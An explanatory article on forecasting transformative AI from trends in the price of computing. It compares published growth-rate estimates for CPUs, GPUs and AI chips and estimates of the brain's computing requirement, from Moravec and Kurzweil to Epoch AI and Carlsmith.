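# Computing-cost trends as predictors of transformative AI, and how to choose the metric

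## What is a computing-cost metric, and why forecast AI with one?

A computing-cost metric tracks how the price of a fixed amount of computing changes over time. The most common one is the amount of arithmetic per second that a dollar of hardware buys. That amount has grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since the 1940s, and forecasters have long used its growth to guess when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. They estimate how much computing such a system would need, then extend the price trend to find the year when that much computing becomes affordable. Grace (2015) reviewed the published analyses of when human-level AI would arrive in *How AI timelines are estimated* and found that about half used this method.

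### The quantities

AI models run mostly on simple arithmetic with numbers that have a fractional part. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a piece of hardware performs each second. Many sources write this rate as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with a count of operations. Older texts often use MIPS instead, meaning millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is any basic step of a program.

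Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. A table in the blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The listed price is $30,603 in both cases, so switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the operations per second per dollar on the same hardware. These are peak speeds, and the share of the peak that a real workload achieves is called its utilisation.

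Chips also have to store and move data. Memory capacity is how many bytes a chip can store nearby, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can move from that memory to its processors. Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips, which matter when a model is too large for one chip. Training builds a model once, and inference, or running the model, happens each time it is used afterward. Training requirements are usually given as a total number of FLOP, while inference requirements are usually given as a rate in FLOP/s, along with enough memory to hold the model.

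Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, usually measured in FLOP/s per dollar and adjusted for inflation. It counts only arithmetic speed, although the hardware's price also covers memory, bandwidth and interconnect.

### Four events that forecasts run together

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles people. Most older forecasts were about human-level AI instead, but large changes in society could well come before AI reaches that level.

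Whichever target a forecaster picks, "when the hardware is ready" can mean several things:

1. The hardware exists: some machine somewhere meets the requirement, at whatever price.
2. One project can afford it.
3. It costs less than the human labour it would replace.
4. Somebody has actually built the AI.

The largest computers can match the brain decades before affordable ones do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) judged that the largest supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and would pass it within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because people are plentiful and a twenty-million-dollar machine would be imitating just one. He therefore based his forecast on when that much computing power would cost about $1,000.

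That threshold is very low. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, pointed out that a $1,000 "brain" working forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. Somebody would surely build it at a million dollars, which brings the date forward by more than a decade. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from the research group AI Impacts, puts the break-even price with human labour higher still, equating a worker at $100 an hour with a machine that costs $2.6 million and lasts three years.

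A further complication is that the cost of training a system mainly determines whether one project can afford it, while the cost of running it mainly determines whether it can compete with wages. Moravec anticipated this split when he imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything inside a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the results into many modest machines. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best-known recent forecast of this type, estimates when somebody will be able to pay for the final training run.

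### The argument as a formula

Suppose a dollar buys c₀ units of computing today, and that this amount grows at a steady proportional rate g. After t years a dollar buys c₀·e^(gt) units, and a budget of B dollars buys B·c₀·e^(gt). Set that equal to the requirement R, take logarithms, and the crossing comes after

t∗ = (1/g) · ln( R / (B·c₀) ) years.

R is the hardware requirement, in the same unit as c₀, and B is the amount somebody will spend. The rate g is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time in years. If t∗ is negative, the crossing has already happened.

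For example, the AMD RX 7600, a consumer graphics card, offered 21.4 trillion FLOP/s for about $270 in 2023, according to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, so c₀ was about 7.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. In this example, R is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which matches the figure for the human brain that the inventor Ray Kurzweil used in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). If we assume, for illustration, a doubling every two and a half years, g is about 0.28. A budget of $1,000 falls short in 2023 by a factor of 126. Closing that gap takes seven doublings, or about 17 years, so the crossing comes around 2040. A budget of $1 million defines a different event for the same chips, and the formula then gives minus seven and a half years, so that crossing came around 2016.

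Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in R or B moves the date by a fixed amount, ln(10)/g, which is 8.3 years here. Kurzweil (2001) made this point in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that brain estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude and the prediction would shift by relatively few years. His argument depends on his fast trend. A tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years if price-performance doubles every year, but by thirteen years if it doubles every four.

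AI Impacts used the same formula but combined the requirement and the budget into one figure, the price-performance at which hardware matches a person at a person's cost. It estimated this threshold at 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, 2017 hardware at 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹, and annual growth at 16 to 78 per cent. These estimates imply that hardware reaches the threshold somewhere between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future. Both ends of that range assume the slowest growth; at 78 per cent a year, the latest date is about ten and a half years away. Using fuller distributions instead of end points, AI Impacts estimated a 30 per cent chance that hardware had already reached the threshold, a 45 per cent chance that it would do so by 2040, and a 25 per cent chance that it would do so later.

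This algebra becomes a forecast of AI only if three premises hold: the trend continues, the forecaster knows how much computing AI requires in the unit whose price the trend measures, and the price of hardware is what holds AI back.

The main reason to expect the trend to continue is that it has continued so far. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, as the finest details on chips approached 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress would soon end, but it then sped up. Kurzweil argued that each computing technology follows an S-curve and flattens out, but a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits did from separate transistors. People who accept this explanation can still disagree widely about the rate of improvement. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* contrasts two extrapolations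 from 2023 to 2030, one of roughly tenfold improvement and one, on Kurzweil's curve, of closer to a thousandfold.

The amount of computing that transformative AI would need is harder to know. When Grace priced several published estimates of the brain's computing power at 2015 rates, the results ran from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour. The unit also matters, because an accurate count of FLOP/s will still give the wrong date if memory access limits the system's speed.

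The premise about what holds AI back is the most contested, and the dispute is old. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the early 1970s were sufficient and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Grace took a position in between, that hardware and software can substitute for each other. In her example from the board game Go, the strong program MoGo played about as well simulating 64 games per move as the weaker FatMan did simulating 1,024. She notes that Go is a narrow case, but if AI in general behaves like this, R falls as software improves and so has no single value.

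If spending grows at a rate b and better algorithms shrink the requirement at a rate a, 1/g becomes 1/(g + a + b). Cotra's model has this form because it multiplies price, spending and algorithmic progress together, as the forum series *Transformative AI and Compute* explains. The larger a and b are, the less the date depends on the price of hardware. If hardware passes the estimated requirement and the predicted AI does not appear, either the estimate was too low or hardware was not the main obstacle.

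### Good, Moravec and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good used hardware components to forecast AI before much data on price trends existed. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. He estimated their cost from the ten billion neurons of the cerebral cortex, but conceded that the estimate might be too high because future electronics would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, moved the date to 1993, give or take a decade. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, that date depended roughly on the arrival of either cheap, fast and well-organised components or a good understanding of language.

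Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the curve and a method for estimating the requirement. He began with the retina, whose job he thought he understood. It performs about a million detections of edges and motion per image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. As a loose check, Moravec compared this with Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the whole brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. On the trend of the 1990s, $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

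This was not his first date. Moravec later set out how his expectations had moved:

| Time of forecast | Requirement (operations per second) | Budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Apollo-scale programme, a few billion dollars | About ten years on |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | One supercomputer-class machine | About twenty years on |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
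| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

Moravec's recollection may simplify what he predicted at the time, since AI Impacts lists a 1978 essay in which he expected cheap brain-equivalent hardware within ten years. Still, most of the slippage in the table's dates came from a change in the event he was forecasting, rather than from hardware falling behind its trend. Between the top row and the bottom one, the requirement rose a hundredfold and the budget fell by a factor of a few million, which together make the target more than eight orders of magnitude stricter. At the long-run pace of about one order of magnitude every five years, hardware takes a little over forty years to make up that difference, which is about how far the date moved.

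Moravec also counted memory, which many of his successors did not. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which gave 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. By his account, computers had kept to that ratio since the 1940s because customers kept asking whether the next dollar was better spent on speed or memory. If the ratio stays constant, a forecaster can track the price of either speed or memory without tracking both.

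Kurzweil made the metric famous. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000 in constant dollars. This speed doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2000. He estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that around 2023. However, his projection changes units from 2000 onwards, when it starts pricing the simpler calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than those of a conventional processor. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he halved the requirement to 10¹⁶ but kept the same date.

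Moravec's hardware forecast for the 2020s was good, but Kurzweil's was too high. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, Kurzweil said that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Honigmann, reviewing the same book, gave 48 billion per dollar, and the RX 7600 falls between the two. All three figures exceed Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on a conversion that Grace used. Kurzweil had forecast 10¹⁶, about 75 times even his own figure. He still called his forecast for 2029 on track in the interview, but he now put the human requirement at about a trillion calculations per second, ten thousand times below his 2005 figure, and forecasters who can revise R that freely will seldom be wrong about a date.

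### Why count computing at all

The main reason to start from the price of hardware is that the alternatives are worse. Chips have data sheets and price lists, so two people who look up the same chip at the same precision should get nearly the same answer. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that the other inputs to AI, data and algorithmic innovation, are harder to measure. Moravec reports that McCarthy jokingly estimated that AI still needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, and there is no price series for scientific insight of that kind.

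Cost per unit of speed also remains usable when the technology changes. Kurzweil preferred it to counting transistors because it captures every kind of improvement at once, including circuit design and component size, and applies equally to machines without transistors. It also changes fairly smoothly, while talent and ideas may not. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base their plans on a related assumption, that general capabilities will not jump sharply while inputs such as computing and research effort grow gradually. Their assumption is explicitly about progress relative to those inputs, not calendar time, so it gives some support to using the metric to measure AI progress but much less to using it to predict dates.

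The metric's best feature is its long record, but the data behind it are weaker than they appear. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run data sets, two of which draw largely on data that Moravec collected. The data sets also measure computing differently. One uses MIPS, one uses FLOP/s, one uses both, and one uses a "standard operation" that mixes additions and multiplications.

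## How fast is computing getting cheaper, and why do estimates differ?

Estimates of how much more computing a dollar buys each year range from about 15 to 90 per cent. In the earlier example, $1,000 of 2023 hardware fell short of the brain estimate by a factor of 126. That gap closes in 35 years at 15 per cent a year, 17 years at 33 per cent and 12 years at 49 per cent. All three rates come from work published since 2020 on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips for AI. Part of the spread reflects real changes in the pace of progress over time, and the rest comes from researchers' choices about what to price.

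### The long record

The economist William Nordhaus built the longest series on computing performance and cost. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, covered 253 devices, from hand calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. He defined cost as the yearly cost of owning a machine plus its operating costs, adjusted for inflation with the GDP price index. Because the tasks changed from plain addition to modern benchmark suites, he had to link several measures of speed together. He found that the real cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the decline coming after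 a break in the trend that he dates to around 1944.

Nordhaus gives the fall in cost as 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 per cent a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, and they are easy to misread. A reader who took 64 per cent as an ordinary yearly fall would conclude that computing per dollar nearly tripled every year. The correct figure is growth of 90 per cent a year, and 45 per cent for the earlier period. Four conversions cover most of the literature:

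- Tenfold in T years means growth of 10^(1/T) − 1 a year.
- Doubling in T years means growth of 2^(1/T) − 1.
- A natural-logarithm rate r means growth of e^r − 1.
- An ordinary yearly fall in cost of d means growth of 1/(1 − d) − 1.

The pace varied from decade to decade. In Nordhaus's regression, computing per dollar grew by about 24 per cent a year from 1975 to 1985 and by about 110 per cent a year over the next decade. He could not determine when the slowdown began or what caused it, and a 2002 version of *The Progress of Computing* had placed it between 1960 and 1980. A slow decade is therefore weak evidence that the long trend has ended.

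AI Impacts compared Nordhaus's early series with three others and concluded that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years, or 78 per cent a year, over the quarter-century to 2015. It found slower growth over the whole period since the 1940s, at a rate that depends on the unit used to measure computing. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose estimates AI Impacts included, used a single collection of processor prices and found tenfold growth every 5.6 years (51 per cent a year) when measured in MIPS, but every 7.7 years (35 per cent a year) when measured in FLOP/s.

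### Graphics chips

GPUs began as chips for drawing images. They do many calculations at once, which suits AI, and by the 2010s they were also the cheapest source of arithmetic. AI Impacts (2017) estimated that computing per dollar from the best-value GPUs grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years, based on launch prices and peak speeds, or every 12 years, based on archived price lists from the benchmarking site Passmark. Both rates are far slower than tenfold in four years.

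Grace (2017) explained why long-run charts are a poor guide to the last few years. A chart that spans fifteen orders of magnitude still looks tidy if each point is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but errors of that size hide half an order of magnitude of recent progress. AI Impacts also reported that its researchers kept getting unbelievable results and searching for the mistake, so the mistakes that remain are probably ones that gave believable results. The group repeated the exercise with more prices in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) and again found slow progress for 32-bit arithmetic.

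The research group Epoch AI found faster progress in a larger sample of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Peak 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 models in the sample that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference may be due to chance. Epoch also suspected that some of the difference came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time.

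A single growth rate can hide a bend. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took Epoch's GPU data and let the trend change in 2015. Growth came out at 39 per cent a year before that date and 21 per cent after it. They also extended Nordhaus's approach to recent CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and found growth of 57 per cent a year in 2000–2005, 23 per cent in 2005–2015 and only 3 per cent in 2015–2022. The last figure is fragile. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computing rose; without that one, growth is about 9 per cent. (Their published rates are base-10 logarithms, so the 1.4 per cent in their text is the 3 per cent given here.)

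Two further estimates cover only chips for AI data centres. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives Epoch AI's figure for leading chip models. Epoch AI's 2026 series, which weights each chip by its sales, grows by 49 per cent a year.

| Series | What it prices | Period | Rate as published | Growth in computing per dollar, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard computations, including running costs | 1945–1980 | Cost falls 37% (logarithmic) | 45 |
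| Nordhaus | The same | 1980–2006 | Cost falls 64% (logarithmic) | 90 |
| AI Impacts | MIPS or FLOP/s, several data sets | About 1990–2015 | Tenfold in 4 years | 78 |
| AI Impacts | FLOP/s | 1940s–2000s | Tenfold in 7.7 years | 35 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs | Decade to 2017 | Tenfold in 10–16 years | 26 to 15 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, launch prices | 2007–2020 | Tenfold in 12.5 years | 20 |
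| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, current prices | 2011–2020 | Tenfold in 17 years | 15 |
| Epoch AI | All GPUs in the sample | 2006–2021 | Doubling in 2.46 years | 33 |
| Epoch AI | GPUs used for machine learning | 2006–2021 | Doubling in 2.07 years | 40 |
| Epoch AI | Best-value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | Doubling in 2.95 years | 26 |
| Coyle and Hampton | Epoch's GPUs, later years only | 2015 onwards | Cost falls 8.1% (base-10 logarithmic) | 21 |
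| Rahman | Leading data-centre GPUs | To 2024 | 30% a year | 30 |
| Epoch AI | Average purchase of AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% a year | 49 |

### Choices behind the differences

Estimates differ partly because AI Impacts tracked the cheapest computing on sale, assuming that buyers look for the best deal, while Epoch's main figure is a trend through all models. When Epoch kept only the best-value GPU of each month, its estimate of growth in computing per dollar fell from 33 to 26 per cent a year. AI Impacts' estimate from launch prices over nearly the same years is 20 per cent, so this choice accounts for about half the gap between the two groups. A trend through all models can rise faster than the best-value trend if poor-value models catch up or disappear.

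A GPU usually gets cheaper after its release, which launch prices don't reflect. For its 2020 study, AI Impacts collected 38,138 later prices for 352 GPUs, apparently from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Computing per dollar took 17 years to grow tenfold at current prices and 12.5 at launch prices, although price cuts might be expected to speed the trend up. Starting both series in 2011 narrows the gap only a little, to 17 years against 13.5. The best current price in early 2011 was already below the best launch price and so had less far to fall, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up in 2017, but ending the current-price series before then still gives 16 years. AI Impacts preferred current prices because they are closer to what people paid, though it did not know how well they matched bulk-order prices.

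The number format mattered more than either of these. In the same study, tenfold growth took about 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic but only about 5 for the specialised 16-bit operations that AI uses.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object to samples that mix gaming cards with data-centre chips, because they give a lot of weight to hardware that AI developers seldom use. They studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers, but launch prices also doubled every 5.03 years. Dividing the speed trend by the price trend shows that speed per dollar grew by roughly 41 per cent a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 32 per cent for 32-bit. The 32-bit figure is close to Epoch's 33 per cent for its mixed sample. For 32-bit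 arithmetic, the class of chip therefore seems to affect growth in speed much more than growth in speed per dollar, because rising prices for data-centre chips offset a good part of their extra speed.

Estimates of data-centre hardware prices also differ in what they include. Epoch's earlier series priced each GPU at an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU Nvidia server, while its 2026 series counts only the chip or the card that carries it. Nordhaus calculated how much such differences matter over a long period. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, so the other parts made up about three-quarters of the price. If that share had risen from zero in 1965, leaving those parts out would change the estimated yearly fall in price only from 45 to 48 per cent. Over three years, the same shift would obscure the trend.

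**Adjusting for inflation** is the least important of the four choices for recent data. Epoch's 2026 series grows by 45 per cent a year in plain dollars and 49 per cent after adjustment by the US consumer price index. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the same index and explains that it shows what else the money could have bought, though it does not track the prices of AI goods. Epoch's earlier series used a producer price index for the data industry, which compares chips with that industry's own prices. Forecasters who want to know when machines undercut human workers have a reason to adjust by wages instead. Nordhaus found that between 1850 and 2006 computing became about 7 trillion times cheaper relative to general prices and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to labour, a tenfold difference that comes to about one and a half percentage points a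 year.

### Epoch's sales-weighted series

Epoch's 2026 series asks what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter. The formula is

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold).

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gains nothing merely by switching to a shorter format. The top of the fraction is all the performance sold in the quarter, and the bottom is all the money spent. This is the same as averaging each chip's performance per dollar with its share of spending as the weight, which is how one can rebuild the series from Epoch's published table. The first quarter of 2023 works out as follows, with an H100 at its 2025 price counting as 1:

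| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending ($ billion, 2025) | Performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| H100/H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Total | 0.92 | 3.78 | 3.47 |

In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $3.78 billion and got 3.47 units of performance, or 0.92 per billion dollars. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent $60.1 billion and got 139.8 units, or 2.32 per billion dollars. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 2.5-fold in eleven quarters, or 2.75 years. Growth between those endpoints averaged about 40 per cent a year (2.5^(1/2.75) = 1.40).

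Epoch's 49 per cent comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly values. The line starts at about 0.71 and ends at about 2.14, a threefold rise. The actual value for the first quarter lies 29 per cent above the line and the value for the last quarter only 9 per cent above it, which is why the endpoints give a lower rate. Both calculations are correct, but neither rate describes how the series moved:

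| Quarter | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 |

Growth was about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the average roughly doubled within a year. The series covers only one such change of generation, so its 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run rate. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is also close to 49 per cent a year and gives that figure some support over a longer period. That comparison includes the one-off gain from tensor cores, circuits for the matrix arithmetic in AI, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49 per cent as the current rate in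 November 2026.

Because the series follows spending, it can change even when no chip does. Between the first and second quarters of 2023, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.87, although the A100 and the H100 both became slightly better value, because spending shifted towards the H100 and away from the "Other" group, which offered more per dollar. The best value in Epoch's data is Google's TPU v6e, which rose from 5.68 in late 2024 to 5.88 at the end of 2025 only because of the inflation adjustment. Over the same five quarters, the average purchase improved by about 125 per cent, its fastest growth, while a best-value series would have been flat. Not every buyer can get the TPU at that price, however, because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit.

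### Is the trend faster than exponential?

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but Kurzweil believes that the doubling time of computing per dollar has been shrinking for more than a century. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* revived the argument in 2023, with a curve on which the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years by then. In this view, studies that find doubling times of two or three years cover only one of Kurzweil's S-curves and miss the jump to the next.

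The best statistical evidence for acceleration comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They examined six long series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, three of them per dollar, and kept only the record-setting machines. For each one they fitted

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance and t is time. As λ approaches zero this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth keeps accelerating and reaches infinity at a finite date. All six estimates of λ were negative and statistically significant, so a single exponential does not fit.

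The acceleration may have come in jumps rather than continuously. Two exponentials joined at a break also fit better than a single exponential in all six series, and they beat the accelerating curve in five on a score that penalises extra parameters. Kurzweil's version, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, came third overall, though the margins were too small to rank the three with confidence. Nordhaus's regression shows progress speeding up around 1945 and again around 1985, with a slower spell in between. If acceleration comes in occasional jumps like these, a forecaster cannot assume that the doubling time will keep shrinking. Nagy and colleagues doubted that a two-part curve would predict well, because a trend that has changed once can change again, but they also warned that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future.

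The 2023 version relies on weaker evidence. Its author fitted the curve to Kurzweil's chart by eye. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber could not find the sources for a later version of that chart or tell whether Kurzweil had adjusted it for inflation, and their own data showed an ordinary exponential. Commenters on the 2023 post pointed out that transistors cannot become smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The post's author replied that cheaper manufacturing can lower prices even if chips stop improving. That is true, but a thousandfold gain by 2030 requires an average doubling time of about 0.7 years, and manufacturing savings would have to be enormous to achieve that.

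A former chip designer raised a more direct objection, using Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware. The hundredfold improvement up to 2003 took six years, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven. The annual rate of improvement therefore fell from about 115 per cent to 52 per cent. Coyle and Hampton's results also suggest a slowdown for both CPUs and GPUs.

Epoch's sales data allow a rough test of the curve after its publication. A doubling time of 0.93 years implies almost an eightfold gain over 2.75 years, but the average purchase improved 2.5-fold. The two measures are not the same. The average grew as fast as the curve implies for about a year from late 2024, but its growth had dropped to between 2 and 3 per cent by the last quarter of 2025.

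## How well do we know what hardware advanced AI needs?

Forecasters know the price trend much better than the hardware requirement. Published estimates of the brain's computing power, the usual stand-in for what advanced AI needs, differ by a factor of 10¹⁶. If the true requirement is k times the estimate, the date given by the crossing-date formula moves by ln(k)/g years, where g is the continuous growth rate of computing per dollar. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series grows 49 per cent a year, which makes g 0.40, so each factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by about 5.8 years.

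| Growth in computing per dollar, % a year | Shift for a tenfold error, years | Shift for four orders of magnitude | Shift for sixteen orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16.5 | 66 | 264 |
| 33 | 8.1 | 32 | 129 |
| 49 | 5.8 | 23 | 92 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 14 | 57 |

Uncertainty about the trend, by contrast, matters more the further hardware has to go. If hardware falls short by a factor of a thousand, Epoch's confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent growth a year spreads the date when it meets the requirement over about nine years, while the whole published range of 15 to 90 per cent spreads it over 39. A forecaster who trusts the recent data on AI chips behind Epoch's interval should therefore find that four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the requirement matter more than the trend, unless the gap is almost eight orders of magnitude. If the forecaster takes the whole range of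 growth rates seriously, the trend matters more once the gap exceeds a factor of about sixty.

### What the brain suggests

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, which depends on how much biology the simulation has to include. Their figures were 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of neurons that send each other pulses, 10²² for the electrical behaviour of the cells, and 10²⁵ if the cells' chemistry matters too. They expected $1 million to buy an ordinary computer this fast in 2042, 2068 and 2087 respectively, at the earliest. The difference of seven orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest figures delays the date by 45 years, or about 6.4 years per order of magnitude.

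An AI system may need much less computing power to do the brain's work than to copy the brain. Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, studied the same question much more thoroughly for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent.

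Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that counts the signals between neurons:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses.
2. Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
4. Modelling each neuron's "decision" to fire takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ neurons again give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

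He thought that learning would probably fit within the same range, and that slower or rarer kinds of signalling would add little.

Carlsmith also checked this range against the retina, with less reassuring results. The retina anticipates movement and adapts to different lighting, among other things, whereas Moravec's estimate assumed that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's 10⁹. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies the figure by 10³ to 10⁶, which gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may use far more arithmetic than necessary. On balance, he found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

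AI chips sold in late 2025 provided an average of about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar for 16-bit arithmetic. At that price, 10¹³ FLOP/s costs a little over $100, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ about $11,000, the top of his main range (10¹⁷) about $1.1 million, and 10²¹ about $11 billion. These prices cover only the chips and assume they run at peak speed. Even so, one large project could afford any of them, so on Carlsmith's numbers, a lack of hardware is no longer the obstacle to running a brain-equivalent system.

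His figures are also amounts that would be enough, not the minimum required. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* likewise treats the brain's computation as an upper bound. A forecaster can use such a figure to estimate the latest date by which hardware should be sufficient, but learns little about how much earlier a cleverly designed system could manage with less.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

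AI Impacts tried to avoid the question of what counts as an operation in the brain by measuring communication instead, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The TEPS benchmark builds a large random network of points and links, then times how quickly a computer can search outward from one point along the links. The score depends on how fast the machine can fetch data from memory and pass it between processors, and hardly at all on arithmetic.

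AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how the brain would score on the benchmark from how often signals cross its synapses. It multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer on the benchmark's list in late 2014 scored 0.23 × 10¹⁴, near the bottom of that range. The comparison assumes that a signal crossing a synapse is equivalent to a computer following one link. It ignores whatever happens inside neurons and a large difference in structure, since points in the benchmark have about 32 links each while neurons have several thousand.

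The change of unit transforms the price. In AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*, which uses 2015 prices and spreads the cost of the machine over five years, a brain-equivalent computer costs:

| What the machine has to match | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic (10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s) | $2 to $700 billion |
| Communication (0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS) | $4,700 to $170,000 |
| Long-term storage (10 to 100 terabytes) | $0.007 to $0.07 |

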